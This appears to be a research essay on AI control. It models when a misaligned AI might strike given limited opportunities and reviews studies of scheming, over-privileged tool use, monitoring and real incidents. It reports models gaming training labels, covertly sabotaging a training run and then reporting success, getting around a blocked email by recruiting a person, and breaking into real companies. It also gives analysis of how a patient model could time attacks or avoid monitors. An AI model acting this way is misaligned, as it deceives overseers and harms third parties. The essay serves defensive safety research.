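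The distribution of quality also matters. In *Declining Search Frictions, Unemployment, and Growth*, Martellini and Menzio (2020) ask why telephones, cars and the internet did not lower unemployment in the United States over 90 years, although they presumably made it easier for workers and firms to find each other. They argue that workers came across more vacancies but accepted a smaller share of them, because both workers and firms became choosier. In their theory, the two effects cancel exactly only if match quality follows a Pareto distribution, which has a heavier upper tail than the exponential, so extremely good matches are less rare.

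A Pareto distribution has the same effect on a model that acts once. Suppose the tail coefficient is 2, so that doubling the quality makes an opportunity four times rarer. The model then acts at a rate of exactly r whether it sees 1,000 opportunities a year or 100. The tenfold cut lowers its threshold from about 31.6 to 10, which makes the average strike about two-thirds smaller.

At the other extreme, if all opportunities are equally good, the model takes the first one. A tenfold cut then reduces its rate of acting tenfold, but with 100 chances a year it would still almost certainly act before replacement. *The Effects of Changes of the Job Offer Arrival Rate* (Van den Berg, 1994) gives conditions under which one of the two opposing effects always dominates, and shows that all the wage distributions popular in empirical research meet them. Nobody knows how opportunities are distributed for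 a misaligned AI model, so the 35% is only an illustration.

The calculation also assumes that the model knows the arrival rate of opportunities, the distribution of their quality and its own chance of replacement, and that it can recognise the quality of each opportunity on sight. A single run of an AI agent has access to its own task and permissions but not to the number of other runs under way. If the model doesn't know that the developer has cut use, it keeps its threshold at 5.25, and its rate of acting falls by the full 90%. A model could still learn about such a cut from company documents or from news reports in its training data.

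All copies must also apply the same threshold, which they can do without communicating because they come from the same training. Lastly, the model must attach no value to continuing its ordinary work. If it did, its threshold would be higher, and Anthropic has raised the possibility that a model might never risk acting.

### Removing the best opportunities

A developer might remove every opportunity of quality above 3, which is only 5% of them under the exponential assumption, and leave the number of ordinary tasks unchanged. The model then gains less by waiting, so its threshold falls to about 2.69 and it will act on any opportunity between 2.69 and 3. Its rate of acting rises from 5.25r to about 18r. If the model is replaced once a year on average, the typical wait before it acts falls from 70 days to 20.

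Removing the best 5% of opportunities limits the quality of any strike to 3 and cuts the model's expected gain by almost half, from 5.25 to 2.69. If harm is proportional to quality, this reduces expected harm more than removing 90% of all opportunities at random. But a developer who judged the measure by the number of incidents would conclude that it had failed badly.

This is a good trade when the remaining strikes are survivable and visible. Iran's cyberattack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, another case that Axelrod and Iliev discuss, spread to 30,000 workstations but did not reach the critical infrastructure, which ran on isolated networks. The company noticed the attack promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. A misaligned model that wrecked a test environment would similarly help the developer by exposing a flaw that every copy shares before any copy had access to systems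 where it could do more harm.

The trade is bad if the smaller strikes go unnoticed. High Stealth lowers the threshold and lets the model act repeatedly, so the assumption of a single strike no longer holds. Many small alterations to safety research might do as much damage as one large act of sabotage. A small strike could also make a large one possible, for instance if the model stole a password that restored the access the developer had removed. Axelrod notes that a threshold need not be the best rule in a broader class of problems involving Markov processes, in which the present state affects the odds of what comes next. A model that can use one opportunity to create another may gain from taking even a poor one.

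The model may also rank opportunities differently from how the developer ranks harms. Quality measures how attractive an opportunity is to the model, so an easy, well-hidden act with terrible consequences could rank below a spectacular one that does limited damage. If every strike did equal damage, removing opportunities with a quality above 3 would make things worse, because the chance of a strike before the model is replaced would rise from 84% to 95%.

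Axelrod suggests a related method for treaties, in which negotiators can sometimes divide a troop withdrawal into stages with roughly equal stakes, so that neither side reaches a moment when surprise is especially tempting. But Axelrod and Iliev conclude that an attacker facing constant stakes should act as soon as possible. The two claims are consistent if a side that broke the treaty at any single stage would lose more than it gained. Equal stakes remove the reason to wait, but they prevent an attack only if they are low enough that attacking isn't worthwhile. An AI developer would therefore need to remove the best opportunities and have a good chance of detecting misuse of the rest.

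If the model doesn't realise that the best opportunities are gone, it will keep waiting for one above 5.25 and never act. That is the safest outcome in the table while it lasts, but the developer gets no warning. If the developer later restores the access, perhaps encouraged by the clean record, the model will still have the same threshold.

### What delay buys, and how replacement can shorten it

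Even a measure that only postpones a strike has some value, because the developer can use the time to detect the problem, retrain the model or replace it. In the example, the tenfold cut lengthens the average wait from about 70 days to 108. Suppose an investigation takes 90 days and is sure to find the flaw. With the cut, the chance that it finishes before the model acts rises from 27% to 43%. Halving the investigation to 45 days would help more, raising the chance to 52% with use unchanged.

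These figures leave out the possibility that the model is replaced during the investigation. They also assume that the model doesn't know about the investigation and that conditions stay the same. If a developer gives its agents wider permissions each quarter, the model's future opportunities improve, which makes waiting more attractive and the eventual strike larger.

The possibility of replacement, by contrast, makes a model less patient. Axelrod and Iliev describe the same pressure in the market for undiscovered software flaws. As more people search for flaws, each one is more likely to become useless before its holder exploits it, so holders lower their thresholds and attack sooner. In the search calculation, doubling the expected rate of replacement lowers the threshold from 5.25 to 4.67, raises the rate of acting by 78%, and reduces the average wait to 39 days. The chance that the model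 acts before it is replaced falls only from 84% to 82%. If its successor has the same flaw, the developer faces the same risk again.

The threshold depends only on the ratio λ/r, so replacing models ten times as often gives each one the same 77% chance of acting as cutting use tenfold. This holds only if the model expects the faster schedule. Otherwise, it keeps its old threshold and has a 34% chance of acting before it is replaced.

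Cutting use can itself create this pressure. Axelrod notes in a footnote to his article, crediting William R. Harris, that if the risk of losing a secret resource is constant per year instead of per event, the risk per event is greater in peacetime, when important events are rare. A government may then prefer to use the resource on something minor. Similarly, a developer who cuts use but keeps the same replacement schedule gives the model fewer opportunities before it is replaced.

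A fixed retirement date is worse than a random one. Van den Berg's *Nonstationarity in job search theory* derives a general equation for how a searcher's threshold moves when conditions change over time. If the only change is an approaching deadline, and the quality of opportunities is still exponentially distributed, the best threshold is the natural logarithm of 1 + n, where n is the number of opportunities the model still expects. The threshold is 6.9 with 1,000 opportunities left, 4.6 with 100, 2.4 with ten, and 0.7 with one. A model that starts with 1,000 expected opportunities has a 99.9% chance of acting before the deadline, provided that even a poor opportunity is worth more to it than nothing.

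A developer who plans to retire a suspect model should remove its high-stakes access first and avoid giving it advance notice. Even without notice, the model may anticipate its retirement, because it may know from its training data how long earlier models lasted. It has no reason to hurry, though, if it expects its successor to pursue the same aims, since it would then lose very little by being replaced.

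### Substitution by terrorists and criminals

There is no long record of a misaligned AI model switching from one opportunity to another over years of use, but there is one for human adversaries. American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Before then, skyjackings had averaged more than 16 a quarter worldwide, according to *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003).

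*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 to find out which other types of attack the attackers turned to. Its statistical method lets the number of attacks of one type depend on the recent numbers of the others, and estimates how the number of each type changed when a policy took effect. The method can therefore detect a rise in kidnappings that accompanies a fall in hijackings, which a study of hijackings alone would miss.

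Sandler reports that the detectors were associated with 14 fewer skyjackings per quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents of other kinds, and 7 more assassinations. On those figures, the additional attacks outnumber those prevented. Enders and Sandler later estimated a much smaller rise in other hostage-taking, of four or five incidents a quarter, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The study also had no comparison group of countries without detectors, so anything else that changed in early 1973 could have influenced the results.

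The United States had a similar experience when it fortified its embassies in October 1976. Attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomatic and military staff outside the compounds increased. Sandler considers these attacks, the attackers' second choice, more harmful to society than the ones the barriers prevented, which makes this another case of mismatched rankings.

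But substitution was only part of the effect. Enders and Sandler found that the metal detectors also reduced incidents involving diplomats, whom the detectors did nothing to protect. Hsu and Apel's *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (2015) re-examined the detectors' effects using a different database and only those groups that had attacked aviation before. It found that some kinds of attack, target and weapon became more common and others less so.

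Criminologists have studied the question much more widely. They call a shift to other crimes "displacement", and a fall in crimes that the measure did not target "diffusion of benefits". *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes the setting of a crime instead of the offender. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 contained evidence on displacement or diffusion, yielding 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%. In 13 studies that allowed the comparison, displacement to nearby places was on average smaller than the reduction in crime.

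This is good evidence against the view that blocking one opportunity merely moves the harm elsewhere. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reached a similar conclusion about policing that concentrates on particular areas. But displacement and diffusion were evenly balanced in the 2009 review largely because of the geographic cases. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, shows that nearly half of the observations concerned movement to other places, where diffusion was more common than displacement (37% against 23%). For changes of offence, target, method or time taken together, displacement appeared in 28% of observations and diffusion in 17%. An AI agent that loses access to one tool and misuses another is closer to those cases than to a burglar who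 moves to the next street.

The underlying studies also vary in quality. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each study was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and that many studies had designs too weak to show whether either had occurred. Displacement is easy to miss if offenders switch to crimes that victims seldom report, such as shoplifting.

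Terrorists may have substituted more than ordinary criminals because they were more determined. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes career criminals as more likely to look for another target, and opportunistic offenders as more likely to give up. For example, a casual shoplifter stopped by security at the local supermarket is unlikely to travel to a distant one. An opportunity-seeking model with stable aims would resemble the career criminal. A model that cheats only when a task makes it easy would be more like the shoplifter, and removing that temptation might end the behaviour.

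Some reasons criminals give up do not apply to AI. Offenders stay close to places and methods they know, and learning a new kind of crime takes time. A general-purpose model that can write database code can probably also edit a deployment script, so losing one route may not delay it for long. Diffusion could still occur. Offenders often overestimate how far a new security measure reaches, and a model unsure which of its remaining permissions the developer was monitoring might also hold back from using them.

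The biggest difference favours the developer. An AI agent starts with the affordances its developer or customer has given it, and they can review these before removing any, whereas a government cannot list every target a terrorist might attack and cannot remove most of them. When the cloud company bars its agent from the production systems, it can check what the agent could still reach, such as the test servers, the code that engineers will later release and the passwords in old configuration files. The code deserves the closest attention, because a flaw hidden there could reach production when an engineer releases it.

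## Experiments on what makes models misbehave and which permissions they use

The case for removing high-stakes access instead of cutting overall use depends on how models behave. If a model is as likely to misbehave on an invoice as on a production system, the developer can estimate the risk by counting queries. If it always uses the least powerful tool that will do the job, the developer can safely leave stronger tools available. Researchers have tested whether models behave in these ways, mostly in simulations, and have also tested whether small trials can predict rare failures in large deployments.

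### Goals, pressure and oversight

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested for scheming, the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal. They built 400 simulated workplaces in which an AI agent has tools, files and an ordinary task that it can complete honestly. In one scenario, an agent auditing a bank's security could secretly make the bank dependent on it. The researchers varied whether the agent had a long-term goal that conflicted with its task, whether it was under pressure (such as a threat of replacement), whether its instructions hinted at how to scheme, and whether it was told that someone was monitoring it.

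Without pressure, a long-term goal or hints, the five models schemed in 22% to 32% of scenarios. Pressure alone raised the rate by 2 to 8.5 percentage points. A long-term goal had by far the largest effect, raising the rate to between 74% and 81% in the four models for which the paper gives figures. The effect of hints varied by model. Replacing light hints with detailed ones raised the rate from 71% to 98% for OpenAI's o1, but only from 63% to 69% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

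These rates are a poor guide to how often agents scheme in real use, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed in it. Their automated judge also seems to flag scheming too readily. In a sample of 250 runs that people had labelled, it caught every case of scheming, and its accuracy and precision were both 83%. Those figures can occur together only if the judge also flagged every innocent run as scheming.

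The effect of the long-term goal is probably overstated too. The researchers selected scenarios by testing a version with a goal and a light hint, so some scenarios were included because a model happened to scheme in that test. Scheming would then fall in any later version, whether or not the goal had caused it. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) describe this general problem in *Propensity Inference* and call it circular analysis. It could explain part of the gap of about 50 points, but probably not all of it.

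Ruan and colleagues did not vary which tools the agent had, which is the main limitation for a developer choosing what to restrict. Their results show that the situation matters, but they do not show that removing access would have prevented any misbehavior. The models tested are also old (o1, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two sizes of Qwen3).

Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, came closer to testing opportunity quality. They independently varied 12 features of 11 simulated settings and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. In one setting, a spam filter could wrongly discard a security alert about an AI. In another, an assistant could hide a message recommending that the company stop using it. Two of the features correspond to parts of opportunity quality: whether the misbehaviour would achieve its purpose, and whether a person would review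 it.

Neither was among the four features with the largest effects, which were an instruction to pursue a goal, a conflict between the AI's goal and people's, an instruction not to misbehave, and an instruction about whether to act independently or consult someone. Strategic features as a group, such as threats and oversight, explained about as much of the behaviour as non-strategic ones, such as the wording of instructions and the amount of irrelevant text. Järviniemi and colleagues found no sign that strategic features mattered more in more capable models, but they did find some evidence that those models were more sensitive to goal conflicts.

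Ruan and colleagues also found little sign that monitoring deters scheming. When they told agents that someone was watching their actions but not their reasoning, scheming rose by about five points in each of the three closed models. With 400 scenarios, a rise of that size in one model could be due to chance, but a strong deterrent should have produced a clear fall.

This is evidence against the view that current models judge their opportunities carefully. It suggests that *a*, the class-weighted formula's term for the chance that the model acts, may depend at least as much on the model's instructions as on its prospects of success. It is weaker evidence about a patient model, which would have little reason to reveal itself by misfiling an email. The first versions of the tests by Järviniemi and colleagues typically produced no misbehaviour, and the researchers had to modify them until some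 appeared.

### When the consequences change

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, and one of their experiments isolates the effect of consequences. They showed models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds and asked whether Sonnet had complied, so the correct answer was always no.

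Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time when told that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train that behaviour out of future models. With the same transcripts and question, it gave the wrong label 3% of the time when told that those labelled "compliant" would be used this way instead. Claude Mythos Preview's error rate went from 86% to 17%. GPT-5.5 was wrong only 11% of the time in the first condition, but this doesn't show that it is a more reliable judge in general, because the researchers had chosen refusals on subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important.

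The errors in labelling transcripts pushed future training in a consistent direction, which makes this a small example of the misalignment cycle that Pistillo and colleagues describe. A developer who counted queries would treat this repetitive work as routine. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 7%, but mainly because the model then gave no valid label in 76% of calls, usually by refusing. When the researchers returned to the looser definition but gave models a formal way to decline, Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 27% of the time.

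In a simulated research project at Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training run that would alter another model's ability to report on itself. It wrote in its reasoning that cancelling the run would alert the team, who would probably restart it. Instead, it replaced a data file with zeros so that the run would finish normally but change nothing, and then reported success. Gemini interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario and openly in eight more. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs, although most of them sometimes intervened openly. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, so it could behave differently in a real laboratory.

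Another scenario shows an agent getting around a restriction. Claude Opus 4.5, playing an assistant at a fictional Anthropic, believed the company was publishing a misleading safety result. After managers told it to drop the matter, the model tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. The model also couldn't post in a channel shared with other companies. It then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee and drafted a post for her to publish there. The scenario's instructions forbade any character from suggesting a leak, so the idea came from the model.

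The block on external email worked, but the agent could still talk to someone who had the access it lacked. One transcript shows only that this can happen. A similar kind of substitution followed when airports introduced metal detectors. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted their scenarios against particular models, and they warn against using their rates to rank models.

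### Choosing a powerful tool when a weaker one would do

A model can use permissions it should have left alone even without a misaligned goal. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios gives an agent a task and six tools, three with low privileges and three with high ones. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task by itself, so an agent never needs a high-privilege tool.

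They define a choice as over-privileged if a less privileged tool that could do the job is still available and the agent has not yet ruled it out. In practice, this means the agent uses a high-privilege tool before it has tried all three low-privilege ones. Each low-privilege tool fails on the first call with a temporary fault, such as a dropped connection, and works on the second. The high-privilege tools work immediately.

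Six of the eleven models chose a high-privilege option they didn't need in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B did so most often, in 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models were most likely to take administrator powers or bypass a safety check, and least likely to apply an action to more users or systems than the task involved.

Failed tool calls caused much of the unnecessary use of high-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only five scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. In one of the benchmark's examples, a small Qwen model was enrolling a student in a biology course when the enrolment tool returned an error saying that its gateway was momentarily unreachable, with an instruction to retry. The model instead switched to an administrator's tool that ignored the enrolment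 rules. A test in which every tool works the first time would miss most of GPT-5.2's overreach, and temporary faults are common in real systems.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that work from "skills", written guides to a type of job that include its limits and the tools it usually requires. In the first of two tests, the agent picks one of 20 skills for a request, and it fails if its choice has more privileges than the least privileged skill that would be enough. In the second, it receives a suitable skill's full document and chooses from every tool in that field of work (email, online shopping or file management). An agent that takes no action also fails either test.

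The ten models failed the first test on 36% to 53% of requests and the second on 45% to 67%. The wording of the request made a large difference:

| Type of request | Lowest failure rate among the ten models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a skill, clear request | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Choosing a skill, wording suggests a wider scope than needed | 75.3% | 87.3% |
| Choosing tools, clear request | 4.5% | 50.9% |
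| Choosing tools, a broader tool is more convenient | 75.0% | 97.8% |
| Choosing tools, request close to the skill's limits | 71.1% | 96.0% |

Some of these failures are less serious than they look. The second test counts any tool outside the minimum set as over-privileged, even one with no more power than the right tool. A broad skill may also be a reasonable choice when a request's wording suggests a wide scope. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made needless high-privilege choices in about 3% of ToolPrivBench scenarios, but it failed 40% of the skill choices and 57% of the tool choices in FORTIS. A developer therefore cannot assume that a rate from one benchmark will hold for its own agents.

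Larger models were not reliably more restrained. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4-mini in every setting, but Claude Opus 4.7 did better overall than Sonnet 4.6.

### Asking for restraint or removing the permission

A developer could leave the powerful tools in place and tell the agent not to use them unnecessarily. Yang and colleagues instructed three small Qwen models to prefer the least privileged tool, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same privilege level before going higher. The models made fewer needless high-privilege choices, but the instructions had less effect once tools began to fail.

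Ordinary safety training did not reliably help either. AgentAlign training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 42% to 7%, but the model chose high-privilege tools unnecessarily more often, with the rate rising from 50% to 61%. It had learned to refuse requests that sound harmful, and a task such as enrolling a student does not.

Training aimed at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues showed models examples of restrained tool use, then trained them by trial and error, giving a full point for finishing a task with low-privilege tools and deducting one for taking a high-privilege tool too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 65% to 27% with almost no loss of general ability, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model reached 19%. The improvement could be smaller with real tools, because the training used the same pattern of faults as the test, in which low-privilege tools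 failed once and then worked.

Li and colleagues didn't test such remedies, but the skill documents in their second test already stated the limits in plain language. Models often treated these limits as optional. Li and colleagues conclude that software outside the model has to enforce permissions.

Suppose an agent does 100 tasks like those in ToolPrivBench and, even after special training, uses a powerful tool needlessly in 27 of them. Giving the agent half as many tasks would leave 13 or 14 such cases. Removing the powerful tools would leave none and, in this benchmark, would not reduce the number of tasks completed as long as the agent retried. Real work sometimes requires the stronger tool, so removing it could prevent some tasks from being completed.

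Most needless uses of a powerful tool do no harm, and neither benchmark gives evidence that the models chose the extra power for some further purpose. They seem to take the easier route. The case for removing high-stakes access is even stronger for an opportunity-seeking model, because it could score perfectly on both benchmarks and follow every instruction about privileges until it gained enough by breaking one.

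Outsiders can exploit spare permissions too. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected four models to 122 real tools for managing cloud servers, databases, email and files. They hid malicious instructions in material the agents read, a technique called prompt injection. The attacks succeeded 85% of the time on average. The experiment tested hijacking rather than unprompted overreach, but an attacker can't make an agent use a permission it doesn't have.

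### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then deploy it on millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this gap by estimating each test query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour. A query that produces a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, but it will almost certainly look safe if the developer tries it only once.

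If query *i* has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer across n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This improves on a single failure rate for all queries because it lets a few queries account for most of the risk. But a small test is unlikely to include the most dangerous ones. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant proportion each time n increases tenfold. They fit this relationship to the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extend it to larger n.

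Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1% (10⁻³), and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1% (10⁻²). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −3 to −2. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries, one query in 10,000 will exceed 4.6% and one in 100,000 will exceed 13%. The developer can therefore predict that some query will elicit the misbehaviour about one time in eight, even if no query it has seen did so more than a few per cent of the time.

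The method works fairly well within its limits. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, while varying the job description in its instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when none of the tested job descriptions had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

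The forecast assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens otherwise. Even with the same distribution, a small test could miss an opportunity-seeking model. In the running example, 10 million tasks contain five good opportunities, so a random sample of 1,000 tasks has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including at least one. If the sample includes none and the model's chance of misbehaving on other tasks is practically zero, the ten highest probabilities will show no trend to extend, and the forecast will predict almost no misbehavior at any scale.

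The developer could solve the sampling problem by putting many more high-stakes tasks into the test and making a separate forecast for them. This would not help if the model could distinguish the test's fake production system from a real one, since the real opportunity would still be missing. A multiple-choice question is an extreme case of a test without a real opportunity, because the model gains nothing by choosing the misaligned answer.

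One result gives a reason for more optimism. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the simulated training run in about half of its attempts, so its behaviour did not follow a sharp threshold. A model that inconsistent might sometimes act on poor opportunities too, and a large test could reveal this before the model got a good opportunity. How much warning a developer would get depends on how steeply the chance of acting rises with the quality of the opportunity, which none of these experiments measured.

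### Inconsistent errors and deliberate ones

If most failures of capable models are accidents, the query-count formula would cover most of the risk. *The Hot Mess of AI*, which came partly out of an Anthropic fellowship programme, is the main evidence for that view. Hägele and colleagues express their split between consistent errors (bias) and varying ones (variance) as follows:

Error = Bias² + Variance

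Bias here is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

More capable models did not reliably make more consistent errors. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

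None of this settles which formula to use, because error-incoherence compares repeated attempts at one task, whereas the two formulas differ in how they treat differences between tasks. Suppose a model sabotages 5% of its attempts at one high-stakes task and never sabotages anything else. If sabotage counts as 1 and honest work as 0, the total error on that task is 0.05, the squared bias is 0.05², or 0.0025, and the variance is 0.0475. Its error-incoherence is 95%, so the sabotage would count as almost pure inconsistency, even though it occurs only where the stakes are high.

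Consistent errors don't prove that a model has an aim either, since it may have learned a wrong fact. Errors that change direction when their consequences do, as Opus 4.8's labels did, are stronger evidence of an aim. Hägele and colleagues warn that bias could come to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing, though they believe this was not a significant problem in their tasks.

Whether a model's errors are inconsistent or consistent affects the choice of remedy. Averaging several attempts reduces variance in proportion to their number, so a developer can cut inconsistent errors without using the model less. This works only if the task is reversible, which rules out actions such as deleting a customer's database. Averaging also leaves bias unchanged, so it would not correct a model whose labels were consistently wrong.

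### The experiment still missing

None of these studies varied the amount of use and the high-stakes access separately while keeping the model and the tasks the same. A direct test could run the cloud company's agent in a simulated business under four conditions. In the first, the agent would do 10,000 tasks, 100 of them with access to production systems. In the second, it would do 1,000 tasks, 10 of them with that access. In the third, it would do all 10,000 tasks but hand the production steps to an engineer. In the fourth, it would do 1,000 tasks and hand the production steps to an engineer.

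If random failures occur once in 1,000 tasks, the full-use groups should have about ten failures each and the reduced-use groups about one each, with or without production access. If the model would also take 5% of its opportunities to attack the production systems, the chance of at least one deliberate attack there should be 99% with full use and production access, 40% with reduced use and production access, and zero in the two groups without access. The researchers would have to run each condition many times, because each simulated business produces only one yes-or-no result on whether an attack occurred.

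Ordinary models might never attack, so the researchers would probably need to include one trained to wait for good opportunities. Testing it could show whether the restrictions work as calculated, but not how common such models are. Telling only some of the agents about the cut in use would show whether agents settle for worse opportunities when they expect fewer. The researchers should also inspect the code that the third group hands to the engineer, since an agent without production access might hide its sabotage there.

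## What records of deployed systems show about where serious incidents arise

Nobody has run that experiment, but AI developers have records of millions of real agent actions and of several serious incidents. The running example assumed that 100 of 10 million tasks were high-stakes, a proportion chosen for easy arithmetic. The records give a rough idea of how rare dangerous actions are in practice. They also show that an agent may get access nobody meant to give it, a problem the example mostly left out.

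### How many agent actions could do serious harm

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the interface other companies use to build products on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Privacy limits kept Anthropic's staff from reading the customers' data, so Claude classified each call based on the instructions and conversation around it.

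About 0.8% of the calls, or 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. About 80% of all calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% is an upper limit because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, while its labels of no involvement were nearly always right.

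The share of actions that are irreversible does not measure how many are high-stakes. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which would rarely cause a catastrophe. An engineer can reverse a bad update to a bank's payment software, but the update could do great damage first.

The share of calls that are irreversible is also lower than the share of jobs that include such a call. If irreversible calls were spread at random, an agent that made 100 calls to finish a job would have a 55% chance of making at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so the share of these jobs that include one would be lower than 55%. Anthropic couldn't calculate the share of jobs because it had no reliable way to link its customers' separate calls into sessions.

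Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how far the agent acted without explicit human instructions. Anthropic then averaged the scores within groups of similar calls. These are some of the groups with high scores:

| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys in ordinary-looking software | 6.0 | 8.0 |
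| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking that systems are running normally | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest calls, including the thefts of data, came from security tests, but it couldn't distinguish tests from real use with its method. It also left out groups of actions that too few customers performed. If one call in 100,000 were high-stakes, the sample would contain only about ten, and if those all came from one or two customers, none would appear in the published groups. The study is good evidence that most agent actions are low-stakes, but much weaker evidence about how many could be catastrophic.

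Human involvement also declined as tasks became more complex. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks as involving a person, compared with 67% on the most complex. A developer who relies on human approval to keep high-stakes tasks safe should check that people are approving them, since the average over all calls may overstate human involvement in those tasks.

### What monitoring inside the companies covers

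Developers can see more of their own agents' work than of their customers'. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system built on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model. After each session ends, the model reads the agent's actions and written reasoning, looks for conduct at odds with the user's intent or the company's rules, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. Because the review happens after the session, it can't stop an irreversible action. The system reviews tens of millions of interactions, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. That figure would be more informative if OpenAI sorted the interactions by what each agent could have accessed.

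*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings from monitoring Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. In 10 million outputs, those rates would mean fewer than 1,000 circumventions and fewer than 20 unauthorised transfers. Like the single *p* in the query-count formula, the rates don't account for severity, so a transfer of test data counts the same as a transfer of a hospital's records.

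Both systems mainly monitored ordinary work, but the most serious incidents of 2026 came from evaluations. Anthropic later admitted that its security effort had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

### Claude's break-ins during hacking exercises

Anthropic tests how well Claude can hack by putting it in a simulated network and asking it to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations during such exercises. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

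In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records, and it continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the exercise from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

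Anthropic found these cases by searching 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it is known to have had it. The three incidents involved six of these runs, or about one in 23,500.

The search also missed some transcripts, and in September Anthropic disclosed that they included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed more closely without finding any other cases as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is one in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower than the first rate.

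A developer needs the rate among runs where the connection was open, and neither figure is that rate. The lower figure is especially misleading because all seven runs came from hacking exercises that one outside partner built.

Cutting use would have been a poor way to prevent these incidents. If Anthropic had dropped half of its test runs at random, it would have had a 1 in 128 chance of avoiding all seven. Dropping half of the exercises at random would have raised that chance to about 1 in 16, because the incidents occurred in four different exercises. Anthropic judged that isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented all seven incidents. They resemble the earlier case in which one misconfiguration opens many tasks at once.

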